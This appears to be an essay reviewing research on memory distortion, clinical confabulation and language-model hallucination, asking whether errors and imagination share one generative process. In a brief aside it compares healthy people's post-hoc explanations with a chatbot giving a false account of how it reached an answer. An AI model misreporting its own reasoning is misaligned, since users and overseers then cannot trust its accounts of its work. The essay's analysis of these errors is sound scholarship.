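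estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × 60, where w = 100 / (100 + noise variance).

Here w is one half, so the best estimate lies halfway between the trace and the average. The angler will remember an 80-centimetre fish as 70 centimetres on average. This distortion makes her memory more accurate overall. Her mean squared error over all the fish would be 100 if she relied on the trace alone, but using the average too cuts it to 50.

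She does worse on the 80-centimetre fish itself. Her estimate is 10 centimetres too low on average, which adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, and halving the noise leaves a variance of 25. The total is 125, compared with 100 for the trace alone. Using the average improves her estimates for fish within about 17 centimetres of the average length, which are about 92% of the fish in the lake, and worsens them for the rest.

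The distortion shrinks as the trace becomes more precise.

| Noise variance | Weight on the trace | Average memory of an 80 cm fish | Mean squared error, all fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 70.0 cm | 50 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 76.0 cm | 20 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 79.8 cm | 1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 80.0 cm | 0 |

In the bottom row the angler remembers every fish exactly. She still knows that the fish average 60 centimetres and how much they vary, so she can imagine a new one just as well. The distortion therefore comes from imprecise storage, not from imagination itself. With a noisy trace she does face a trade-off between distortion and accuracy. Ignoring the average would remove the distortion but double her mean squared error, though she could still imagine new fish.

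Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory generalises the example by giving the smallest average error possible for a given number of stored bits. For these fish it is 100 × 2^(−2R), where R is the number of bits stored per fish. With no bits, the angler can only say 60 every time, and her error is 100. Half a bit reduces the error to 50, the same as with the noisy trace, and every further bit divides it by four.

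### Filling in what nobody noticed

A memory can also lack information because the person never took it in. *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who looks at a watermill and ignores the creek beside it. The person may later remember a creek that looks quite different from the real one.

Their model works on pictures of handwritten digits, in four steps:

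1. An encoder network turns the picture into a small grid of code numbers, each standing for a typical set of visual features. The grid takes up about a thirtieth of the space, with little loss.
2. The model keeps only the upper rows of the grid, as a simple stand-in for limited attention.
3. At recall, another network predicts the missing entries one at a time from those that come before. It has learned from many complete grids which entries tend to follow which.
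4. A decoder network turns the completed grid back into a picture.

The prediction step resembles what a language model does, since both continue a sequence with something plausible.

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Zöllner and colleagues, in which people explored a virtual apartment. Some objects were in expected places, such as a microwave in the kitchen, and others were not, such as a toaster in the bathroom. In the model's pictures, the backgrounds corresponded to rooms. During training, the digits 0 to 3 always appeared with triangles, 4 to 6 with squares, and 7 to 9 with circles. The test included mismatches, such as a 5 with circles. When the model had kept only the top half of the grid, which held the digit but not the background, it tended to fill in squares around the 5.

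Both people and the model did better with expected combinations than with unexpected ones, and better at higher attention levels. When they got an unexpected combination wrong, they more often gave the expected room or background than an unrelated one. Fayyaz and colleagues chose the model's attention levels to fit the human results, and they acknowledge that it "does not yet have strong explanatory power". However, they did not tune the proportion of wrong answers that gave the expected background rather than an unrelated one, and this also matched the human data.

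The prediction network can also generate a new picture from an empty grid. This ability does not depend on the model's memory errors. If the model stored the whole grid, the network would have nothing to fill in at recall, but it could still generate new pictures.

Fayyaz and colleagues think that filling in mainly makes up for things people did not attend to, and that it may help them generalise. Saving space is probably a smaller benefit, since they estimate that filling in reduces storage by a factor of two at most, compared with 30 for the encoder. More storage would not help someone remember a creek they never looked at, though they could still leave the creek out of their account.

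### Training a generator on replayed memories

The angler in the fish example already knows the average. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) model how the brain might learn such regularities from its own memories. One network, a modern version of Hopfield's network, represents the hippocampus and stores an image after a single presentation. When it receives random noise, it settles into one of its stored images, which imitates how the hippocampus replays past activity during rest.

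Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 images of simple scenes in this network and used 10,000 replayed images to train another network, a variational autoencoder that represents the cortex. The autoencoder compresses each image into 20 numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Changing these numbers can alter the rebuilt scene in meaningful ways, such as turning a cylinder into a sphere.

The model generates an imagined scene when it is given a new code, which is a set of numbers. The new code can lie between the codes for two stored scenes or come from arithmetic on codes. Subtracting one scene's code from another's gives the difference between them, and adding this difference to a third scene's code makes the same change to that scene.

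The same network distorts what it recalls. It reconstructs handwritten digits as more typical of their kind, just as the long fish came back shorter. It widens the view in scenes shown unusually close up and narrows it in scenes shown from unusually far away. People make similar errors with photographs, although psychologists debate exactly when. In a simulation of the DRM task, the network first learned from simple stories which words tend to occur together. It then often produced the critical lure, and did so more often with longer lists, as people do.

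A more elaborate version of the model stores the generator's code for a scene plus any details that the generator predicted badly. Spens and Burgess varied how large the prediction error had to be before the model stored a detail. Storing only the worst-predicted details saved space but made the recalled scenes more typical and less accurate. Storing more details took more space but made the scenes less typical and more accurate. The generator was the same in both cases, so the model could become more accurate without losing any ability to imagine, as long as it had room for the extra details.

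A defender of the strong reading could reply that the generator has to compress in order to learn. If a network could simply copy every pixel, it might not learn to represent shape and colour separately, and might then be unable to recombine them. This is a good argument that imagination needs a compressed model of the world, but a system with such a model can also keep exact records. The hippocampal network in these simulations does so, because Spens and Burgess did not limit its capacity or delete anything from it. They assume that a brain needs to free up the space, which is plausible, but this does not show that imagination requires deleting the records.

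### Recombining stored events

*GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Schacter and Addis's idea that people imagine events using parts of particular memories. Its model represents a picture of a coloured digit with separate codes for the digit, the colour and the remaining detail, such as the handwriting. A "cortical" network makes these codes and can turn them back into a picture. A "hippocampal" network compresses them further into a key, which can also record when the event happened. The model stores the codes under that key and later retrieves them by finding the key that best matches a cue.

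The model can lose information in two places, with different results. If the cortical network has little capacity, the model finds the right memory but the picture lacks detail. With no capacity for individual detail, it reconstructs every red 3 as nearly the same image. With 8 nats (about 11.5 bits), the pictures are almost perfect. If the hippocampal network has little capacity, the keys become hard to tell apart, so the model more often fails to find the right memory, especially in a long list. When the time of each event counts for less in the search, the model also tends to recall items out of order, jumping to a similar item instead of the next one.

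To test imagination, D'Alessandro and colleagues removed one combination from the training pictures, such as every red 5. The model could still combine the code for 5 with the code for red, and separate image classifiers recognised the result. It could also make a red 2 in the handwriting of a stored green 2. Pictures made this way were closer to the stored ones than pictures the model generated from its general knowledge of 2s and red.

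When D'Alessandro and colleagues cut the cortical network's capacity to 1 nat, these recombined pictures lost their individual handwriting and began to look alike. The version of the model with more precise storage therefore had more accurate memories and was also better at imagining specific new events, whereas the strong reading would suggest a conflict between the two.

The errors in all three models are mostly slips towards what is typical or similar. None of the simulations reproduces the error that Carpenter and Schacter found, in which recombining two scenes puts the brown couch in the wrong room. D'Alessandro and colleagues suggest that a similar error could occur if their model stored a recombined picture as though it were a new experience, but they call this speculative and did not simulate it.

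### Memories that nobody stored

The mixtures that Hopfield's network sometimes produces are spurious states, meaning stable states that match no stored pattern. For decades researchers regarded them as defects. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reviews what they learned. With Hopfield's original learning rule and random patterns, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 140 patterns, and beyond that point it loses them all at once. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner later proved that a better choice of connections would allow up to 2,000, so much of the limit came from the learning rule. Hopfield also proposed an "unlearning" procedure that weakens spurious states but does not eliminate them all.

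A network that has stored the values 50 and 70 can blend them into 60, a value it never stored. The network's possible states form a landscape in which it always moves downhill, and each memory is a dip. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) describes modern networks in which the shape of the landscape depends on a sum of bell curves, one around each stored value. If these curves have a standard deviation of 10 or more, the two dips merge into one at 60. If the curves are much narrower, each value keeps its own dip, so greater precision removes the error, as in the fish example.

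Pham, Raya and colleagues looked for spurious states in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They trained models on sets drawn from four image collections, ranging in size from two images to a whole collection, and sorted the output into three types. Memorised images closely matched a training image. Spurious images matched no training image but appeared repeatedly in the output. Generalised images neither matched a training image nor recurred in the output.

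Models trained on little data mostly produced copies, those trained on a lot mostly produced new images, and spurious images were most common in between. One model repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve after training on shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none. Pham and colleagues call spurious states "the first signs of generative capabilities". *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) goes further and treats generalisation itself as a failure to store every example as a memory.

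These results support the weak reading, because one process produces copies, blends and new images, depending on how much data the model has to store. They give less support to the strong reading, because spurious images became rarer again as training sets grew, while new images became more common. A model can therefore generalise well without many spurious states, whatever part they play in the change. Pham and colleagues also warn that spurious states need not be mixtures of stored examples.

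Some evidence suggests that exact memory and generalisation conflict. In Pham's thesis, text diffusion models were trained on larger and larger shares of a collection, then tested on restoring sentences in which some words had been replaced with random ones. As the training set grew, the models became worse at restoring sentences they had seen and better at restoring new ones, until they did about equally well on both. Larger models reached this point later, so the conflict depends at least partly on capacity. Pham also cites work by Kalaj and colleagues in which a network formed stable states near examples it had never seen while keeping the patterns it had stored.

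Repetition may matter as well as capacity. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* proposes that a single learning rule can lead a network to store an item it is trained on many times, or to learn what many items have in common when it is trained on each one once. People live through each event only once, but replay in the hippocampus could supply the repetition.

### From simulated memories to language models

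Most of these models handle only small pictures. The memory models among them are also weaker as evidence because their designers built them to reproduce errors that psychologists had already found. If such a model reproduces a human error, compression is a possible cause of that error, but there could be others.

Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, bring the idea closer to chatbots by using a language model, Mistral 7B, as the cortex. The hippocampal store keeps a compressed gist of each story and, in the fuller version, its most surprising phrases. At recall, the language model receives these in its context and reconstructs the story. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the store kept the detail that she had napped on the way, and the reconstruction added that her favourite part was the shark tank.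 Storing more of each story made recall more accurate but took more space.

They also repeated Bartlett's experiment with copies of the language model that had first been trained on different sets of Wikipedia articles. Each copy was then trained on "War of the Ghosts" and retold it. In the retelling from the copy trained on health articles, a doctor bandaged the wounded man. The copy trained on sports articles produced a story in which the men played football and the team from Egulac won. Some distortion remained even when the model always picked the most likely next word, so random choice was not the only cause.

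In another simulation that bears directly on the strong reading, Spens and Burgess trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, on routes through thousands of small grids whose locations had random names. The model could then retrieve two stored routes through an unfamiliar grid and work out a connection that neither contained. For simplicity, they stored these routes in full. The exact records did not prevent flexible inference, and the model did better with them than without. The task was artificial and had one right answer, so the result is only weak evidence about open-ended imagination.

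Spens and Burgess do not claim that language models mirror the brain. An ordinary chatbot has a generator, in its weights, but it lacks another important part of their model, a separate store with a trace of each text it learned from. Documents that a search engine adds to the context can play that role. Without them, a chatbot asked about an obscure fact may have no trace of that fact to guide its answer.

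Even then, the two would answer differently. The angler minimizes her mean squared error by answering 60, the average. A language model may instead give one specific length from the plausible range, as it might give a specific date for an obscure battle. If it picked at random from the lengths of the fish in the lake, its mean squared error would be 200, twice the angler's. Compression can explain why the information is missing, but not why a system gives a precise answer instead of a vague one or "I don't know."

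## Confabulation in patients, healthy people and language models

In the broadest sense, confabulation means giving a false answer and believing it. Neurologists often mean something narrower, and computer scientists have recently added their own technical definitions. The choice of definition matters because Schacter and Addis's theory is about healthy memory, whereas doctors first used the word for patients. Even if a healthy person's errors are by-products of a useful process, the errors of someone with brain damage may not be.

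### Patients who confabulate

HW, a 61-year-old man, had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after an operation for a brain haemorrhage. In 1987, an interviewer asked him how long he had been married, and he said about four months. He then said he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and joked that this was not bad for four months. When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW said that he and his wife had adopted them. He had actually been married for more than 30 years. Moscovitch (1995), in the book chapter *Confabulation*, calls such statements "honest lying" because the patient does not know that they are false.

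According to an old theory, patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory or to avoid embarrassment. Moscovitch accepts this for the adoption story, which HW needed to reconcile a four-month marriage with grown-up children. But the theory does not explain why HW first said he had been married for four months, or why he still believed it after the interviewer corrected him. Moscovitch also notes that confabulating patients most often give no answer when they fail to answer a question correctly. A language model that invents a citation is filling a gap, so its error is more like HW's adoption story than his claim about the four months.

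In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman, building on older work, proposed two types of confabulation. Provoked confabulation is a brief wrong answer to a question that tests memory. Spontaneous confabulation is more elaborate and needs little or no prompting. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a spontaneous case. C, a heavy drinker of 61, had a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1. In the early 2000s he believed that it was 1976 and that he was 42. He said his brother had emigrated, though his brother visited him every week. He also said that he had recently married a girl in Lancaster and had worked the previous year as an aircraft technician, both of which had been true decades earlier.

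Kopelman attributes C's confabulation to shrinkage of the frontal lobes. *Confabulations and related disorders* (Dalla Barba and Kopelman, 2016) introduces a journal issue with several theories of how such damage leads to false statements. Asaf Gilboa and Moscovitch suggest that the lower middle part of the frontal lobes normally keeps track of what is relevant to the present situation and stops people from acting on irrelevant memories. On this theory, C's memories of the 1970s were real, but nothing stopped him from applying them to the present. The hippocampus must still be at least partly intact, because a patient has to retrieve something to confabulate.

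This is a different explanation from the one that Schacter and Addis give for ordinary errors. HW and C confabulated because part of the system had failed, so their errors are not evidence that healthy memory must produce any. Recovery also works against the strong reading. One study in the issue followed confabulating patients for nine months and found that confabulation subsided as their memory and their ability to plan and control their thinking improved. These patients made fewer false statements and also regained abilities. (Another study found that many confabulations persisted, especially when patients mistook a habit for a particular event.)

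Provoked confabulation is closer to normal memory. *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*, an article in Psychiatric Times, explains that when a memory is very weak, for example after a long time, normal reconstruction can produce a distorted or plainly wrong answer. Moscovitch goes further and sees confabulating patients in general as an exaggerated example of what happens in everyone. But patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease also produce provoked confabulations, and Dalla Barba and Kopelman ask whether the two types are distinct or lie on a continuum.

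### Healthy people who explain their choices

Some researchers use the word "confabulation" for healthy people too. In the same journal issue, Max Coltheart argues that confabulation is part of a general drive to understand why things happen. A standard example comes from an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. Passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

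The passers-by remembered which pair they had chosen but did not know what had caused the choice, so they offered a plausible reason. A chatbot makes a similar error if it gives a false account of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right.

Kopelman prefers to reserve "confabulation" for false memories in patients with neurological amnesia, since a broader use may group together errors with different causes. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review, describes a similar division in the literature. Researchers associate confabulation mostly with clinical groups, whereas anyone can have false memories, which some researchers consider adaptive. Schacter and Addis built their case on false memories of this ordinary kind. Calling a chatbot's errors confabulations therefore compares it with patients such as C, unless the writer says otherwise,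 while citing constructive memory compares it with healthy people.

### A retained trace or a reliable process

The philosopher Sarah Robins distinguishes misremembering from confabulating by whether the person has kept any information from the event. Someone who falsely remembers "sleep" after studying a list of related words has kept the theme of the list, so they are misremembering. Researchers have also led people to remember a childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. Robins counts this as confabulation because there was no event to keep information from, although the false memory may contain pieces of other events.

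Michaelian objects that a trace can contribute too little to matter. Suppose a patient with a badly damaged memory describes a conversation he had with his wife yesterday. He gets the topic and the place wrong, and has retained only the fact that they talked. By Robins's test he is misremembering, because he has retained something true, but Michaelian thinks he is confabulating. The case may be clearer if he has retained even less, perhaps only a memory of the dress his wife was wearing, and has made up the rest.

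Michaelian therefore asks whether the process that produced the memory tends to give accurate results. People who falsely recognise "sleep" also correctly recognise many of the words they studied, so he treats the mistake as an occasional error by a reliable process. His example of an unreliable process comes from SD, a former runner with a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD said he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. He had once injured that knee while running, but he combined these details from his past in a way that was unlikely to be true.

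On this view, people who falsely remember getting lost in a mall have failed to monitor the source of the memory, not confabulated. They imagined the event because a researcher asked them to, and later mistook what they had imagined for a memory.

Robins replies that nobody knows whether patients make more errors than healthy people, because attempts at remembering are hard to count outside the laboratory. Michaelian answers that he doesn't claim they do. His test concerns how a process tends to perform, and a patient could have an unreliable process but seldom use it.

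Michaelian is right that a tiny trace should not decide the matter, but to apply his own test we must say which process we are assessing. When a man who remembers faces reliably but names badly gets a name wrong, the process could be "remembering people", which is fairly reliable, or "remembering names", which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is especially difficult for language models because they produce every answer by predicting the next word.

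### Three false answers from a model

To apply either test to a language model, we have to replace the remembered event with the subject of the answer. A trace is then information about that subject in the model's weights. The table shows how the tests classify three typical errors.

| False answer | Robins's test | Michaelian's test |
|---|---|---|
| A real paper with the wrong year | Misremembering | Misremembering, if the model usually dates such papers correctly |
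| A citation of a paper that does not exist | Confabulating | Confabulating, if such citations are seldom real |
| A biography that mixes two real people | Misremembering, if the model has kept facts about the person in question | Depends on how often the model mixes up such people |

A model that gives the wrong year for an obscure paper may have retained the title and authors but nothing about the date. Under Robins's test, the citation as a whole counts as misremembering, because the model retained information about the paper, but the year alone counts as confabulation. For language models, it makes more sense to test each claim separately, since a single sentence can contain some details that the model retained and others that it made up.

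The invented citation may contain real parts, such as the surname of someone who works in the field and the name of an existing journal. Robins would still not count it as misremembering, because a trace has to come from the thing described and the paper does not exist. Michaelian's test also rules out misremembering, but only if we define the process narrowly. Next-word prediction is fairly reliable on familiar subjects, so if we treat it all as one process, the invented citation is an occasional error by a reliable system. The process is better described as "citing papers on a subject the model knows little about", because this description helps a user judge how far to trust the next citation.

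The tests differ most on the biography. Suppose a model describes a chemist correctly but adds a prize that another chemist of the same name won. It has kept plenty of information about the first chemist, and it may seldom make such mistakes, so this would count as misremembering on both tests. But if the model gets only the surname right, its answer is more like SD's story about the race. It still counts as misremembering on Robins's test, which seems wrong. Marcus's pet chicken Henrietta may be a blend of this kind.

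Michaelian's full classification also depends on where the content came from. If a man reads about a forgotten holiday in his diary and merely repeats what it says, he has relearned the event rather than remembered it. If the diary is wrong, he has relearned something false. The same description fits a chatbot that copies a false statement from a search result, as Copilot may have done with the Channel crossing.

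### Clinical terms for model errors

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made an early case for replacing the term "hallucination" with "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. A hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause, and language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction that draws on existing knowledge and context, which they think describes a model's output more accurately. They also compare language models to the left half of the brain working without the right, which they describe as literal-minded and too confident. In this comparison, a person who checks the model's output would supply the judgement of the missing right half.

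The argument about the word is sensible, but the neurological comparison works less well. Dalla Barba and Kopelman's issue includes a review of confabulation after damage to the right side of the brain. These patients may be unaware that their left side is paralysed, or deny that their left arm is theirs. The review states that these are not memory confabulations, so the comparison with them does not support an analogy with constructive memory.

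Smith and colleagues also suggest that models confabulate because their output is partly random. Randomness cannot be the only cause, since Spens and Burgess's model distorted Bartlett's story even when its output was not random.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects that "confabulation" also assumes too much, because it implies an agent with some attitude to the truth. This is a fair objection to calling a model's errors "honest lying", since honesty requires the ability to lie. It is a weaker objection to definitions that refer only to patterns in a model's answers.

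*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 workshop paper, turns Kopelman's 1987 distinction into such a definition. It uses three measurements:

- how sure the model was of each successive token, as a sign of confident delivery
- how much it elaborated
- how far the confidence it reported exceeded its actual confidence, as a sign of poor self-monitoring

The researchers applied the distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to 200 answers that a small 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave to trivia questions. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. The researchers classified 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulation and 37% as provoked. With reasoning switched off, it declined to answer 69% of the time. Its accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

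The change between the two settings is the most useful result. Two equally inaccurate systems can differ greatly in how often they make things up, and here a single model showed both patterns. But the label "spontaneous" is misleading, because every answer was a response to a trivia question, whereas C's false beliefs shaped what he said about his whole life, including things nobody had asked about. A long, confident wrong answer resembles spontaneous confabulation in style, but this does not show a similar cause.

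### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by whether it can ever answer the question correctly. They reword the question, change the instructions and vary how the software picks each word, without adding hints. If the model answers correctly under any of these conditions, they call its original error a semantic illusion. If it is always wrong and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and infer that the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. If it is always wrong but expresses doubt at least once, they put the error in a separate category and do not count it as a hallucination.

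The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", failing to use their knowledge that it was Noah who built the ark.

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the instructions also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, and the share of errors with some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. A single expression of doubt under any condition was enough to move an error out of the confabulation category, so the drop does not mean that the models usually admitted ignorance on those questions.

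The two kinds of error also respond differently to correction. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, without giving any of them the reworded questions. The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. We would expect this improvement if the models lacked the knowledge, but outside information still often failed to help.

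A weakness of the test is that it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Suppose a model doesn't know when a poet died and has a one in ten chance of guessing the year. If it guesses independently for each of ten rewordings, the chance that it is right at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kim and colleagues would then classify its error as a semantic illusion, while Michaelian would call the correct guess a veridical confabulation. This problem may be common, because on a typical question that Kim and colleagues classified as a semantic illusion, Gemma was right for only 17% of the rewordings and Llama for 13%. Many trivia questions are much harder to guess than a year, so some of these correct answers must reflect real knowledge. But a stricter test would require the model to be right more often than it would be by guessing.

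Two years earlier, Farquhar and colleagues had given "confabulation" nearly the opposite meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They used it for false answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to pick words. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong answer a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because the model sometimes answers correctly.

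The definitions also differ on whether a model is confabulating when it always gives the same wrong answer. If it learned a common misconception from its training text, Farquhar and colleagues exclude the error, while Kim and colleagues count it as a confabulation as long as no rewording produces the right answer or an expression of doubt. The two definitions are incompatible even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the word in Farquhar's sense, describing confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent. Figures for how often models confabulate are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

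### The closest human errors

When a language model gives the wrong year for a well-known paper, the error is most like an ordinary false memory. Storms made similar mistakes when he misdated events from his diary. A biography that is correct except for one borrowed detail is like remembering a friend's dog at the wrong picnic. These model errors best fit the comparison with constructive memory, because the model has kept real information but put some of it in the wrong place.

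Semantic illusions in language models resemble the errors people made in Guerin's picture experiment. People had stored the details they needed but often failed to use them until they saw the original picture again. If rewording a question helps a model in the same way, then how the model stores facts does not make the error inevitable.

A language model's invented citation is closest to provoked confabulation. Someone asks a direct question, and the model gives a specific answer despite having little or no relevant information. Healthy people can make this error when a memory is weak, but they can often avoid it by leaving out what they are unsure of, as the people on Diamond's art tour did.

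Spontaneous confabulation is the worst match for confabulation in language models. The patient C could once tell 1976 from the present and lost that ability through brain damage, whereas a language model that invents a citation may be working exactly as it did when its developers finished training it.

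## Recombination in language models

The third premise of the argument is that if a language model can confabulate while working normally, its false statements may come from the same process as its useful new ones. To test this, researchers need to find cases where a model combines things it learned separately, and check whether the results include both truths and falsehoods. Some have given models tasks from memory research, and others have trained models on facts about invented people.

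### Word lists and recombined pairs

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave the DRM task to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model read 120 words from eight lists and then judged 48 test words, half of which it had read. It recognised all of those, but it also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures, compared with 5.3% of other unshown words. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no lures, whereas people often accept most of them.

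Cao and colleagues treat GPT-4.1's false acceptance of lures as a human-like effect, and they also use it to measure how well the model generalises. The result can't support the third premise, because the same number measures both the error and the benefit. They would have needed a separate measure of the benefit, as Warner and colleagues had when they tested people.

Another of their experiments comes closer to recombination. GPT-4.1 read 980 statements that paired made-up objects with made-up locations. Some objects and locations appeared in only one pair, and others in as many as 20. The model then judged the 980 true pairs and 980 false ones made by re-pairing objects and locations from the list. Across five runs, each with new names, it accepted 16.9% of the false pairs when the object and location had each appeared once, and 52.5% when they had each appeared 20 times. It recognised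 97.0% and 98.8% of the corresponding true pairs.

The model had clearly retained the true pairs. Its answers seem to have depended partly on how familiar the parts of each pair were, so it accepted pairings of names that appeared throughout the list but never together. Human memory showed the same trend in a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, which Cao and colleagues use for comparison. People's false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item went from one to four.

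The rise in the model's errors is less dramatic than it looks. The model became slightly more willing to accept true pairs too, and after adjusting for this, its ability to tell true pairs from false ones did not fall steadily as the number of pairs grew. The length of the test also mattered. All the questions and answers stayed in one growing context, and the model accepted about 13% of false pairs at the start and 65% at the end.

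These errors resemble misremembering which room the brown couch was in. However, Carpenter and Schacter's participants made their extra errors after a useful inference, while GPT-4.1's task involved no inference.

### Conflicting results for larger models

A model's size seems to matter in the DRM task, though studies disagree about how. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three open models, using 30 wordings of the instructions. Among the smaller versions, Gemma 2 accepted 20% of the lures, Llama 3.1 accepted 7%, and Qwen2 accepted 32%, but Qwen2 accepted unrelated words just as often. The larger versions accepted about 1% or none. People accept about 70% of the lures from the same lists.

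In July 2026, Hou, Jiang and colleagues published *CogBattery*, a set of 13 psychological tasks they had given to 54 open models. On average, the models accepted 45.1% of the lures, compared with 76.5% for people, but this average is misleading because only 21 of the models could reliably tell shown words from unshown ones. Those 21 accepted lures about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated words, close to the human difference of 46 points. Among the nine largest models, the difference was still about 35 points.

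The last figure is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that de Langis and colleagues found for models of similar size. The two studies used different models, lists and instructions, and neither was designed to explain such a difference. Hou and colleagues did not test closed models, so their results also don't show how well the strongest current systems would do.

### A verbatim record and a summary

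All these tests put the words in the model's context, where a language model has an advantage over people. A mechanism called attention compares the current position in the text with every earlier token and draws information from the ones that match, so the context works much like a page the model can look back at. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. In a control task from *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), two models always identified which of two words had appeared in a list of 48.

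During the DRM task, a language model can refer to the word lists in its context. It has no such text to refer to when it is asked about an obscure chemist without any documents, so a low error rate on the word lists is a poor guide to how well it will answer that question.

Hybrid language models let researchers test what happens when a model can no longer look back at the text. These models combine attention, which keeps a record of the text, with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had such models read DRM lists, then deleted either attention's record or the summary before asking whether a given word had been on the list.

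| Model | Lures accepted, intact model | Lures accepted, summary only | Unrelated words accepted, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 72% | 0% |

The intact models accepted no lures. With only the summary, the models often accepted "sleep" after a list of related words. They also accepted some words that combined parts of two listed words, such as "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts, depending on which part.

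The summary was also useful for following instructions. When the context told Qwen3.5-4B to answer only in a certain language, it obeyed 70% of the time with the summary alone and 1% of the time with attention's record alone. The two stores are rather like the gist and verbatim traces in fuzzy-trace theory. The intact model, which had both, followed the instruction 97% of the time and rejected every lure. So when an exact record was available, the errors disappeared and the benefits of the summary remained. Following an instruction isn't the same as producing something new, but one would expect this pattern if the strong reading were false.

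Some of the errors may be side effects of the deletion, which leaves a model in a state it never encountered in training. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of the lures whichever store remained. With only attention's record, Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the lures and more than half of the unrelated words, so it had apparently lost much of its ability to do the task.

An even simpler system makes the same error. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) encoded the words of 24 DRM lists as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and are similar for related words. A test word counted as remembered if its numbers were close enough to those of the listed words. With a cut-off strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system still accepted 58.3% of the lures. The study concludes that false memories need no special mechanism beyond the arrangement of meanings. This seems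 right for a system that compares only meanings, but a program that also compared spelling would reject every lure.

A language model's weights are more like a summary of the training text than a copy of it. As Marcus pointed out, they sometimes store a passage almost word for word, but for most facts they store only traces of the text.

### Facts about invented people

Researchers can study what models do with facts in their weights by teaching them new facts through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. For each group, the training text gave one fact about everybody, such as that they live in Paris, and a second fact, such as that they speak French, about only four people. The researchers then tested whether the model would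 predict the second fact for the other 16.

Huang and colleagues repeated this with arbitrary links. One version linked people's country of birth to a programming language, so everyone born in Brazil might code in Assembly. Others linked people's professions to colours they disliked, or their sports to the music they listened to. A fifth version paired real cities with the wrong languages, such as Paris with Mandarin. They call it generalisation when a model extends the true link between city and language to new people, and hallucination when it extends any of the others.

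They scored each model by where the predicted answer came in a ranking of ten candidates, with 0 for first place. The candidates were the five possible first facts and the five possible second facts. A model that ranked all ten at random would average 4.5. One that ranked the five programming languages first, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
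|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
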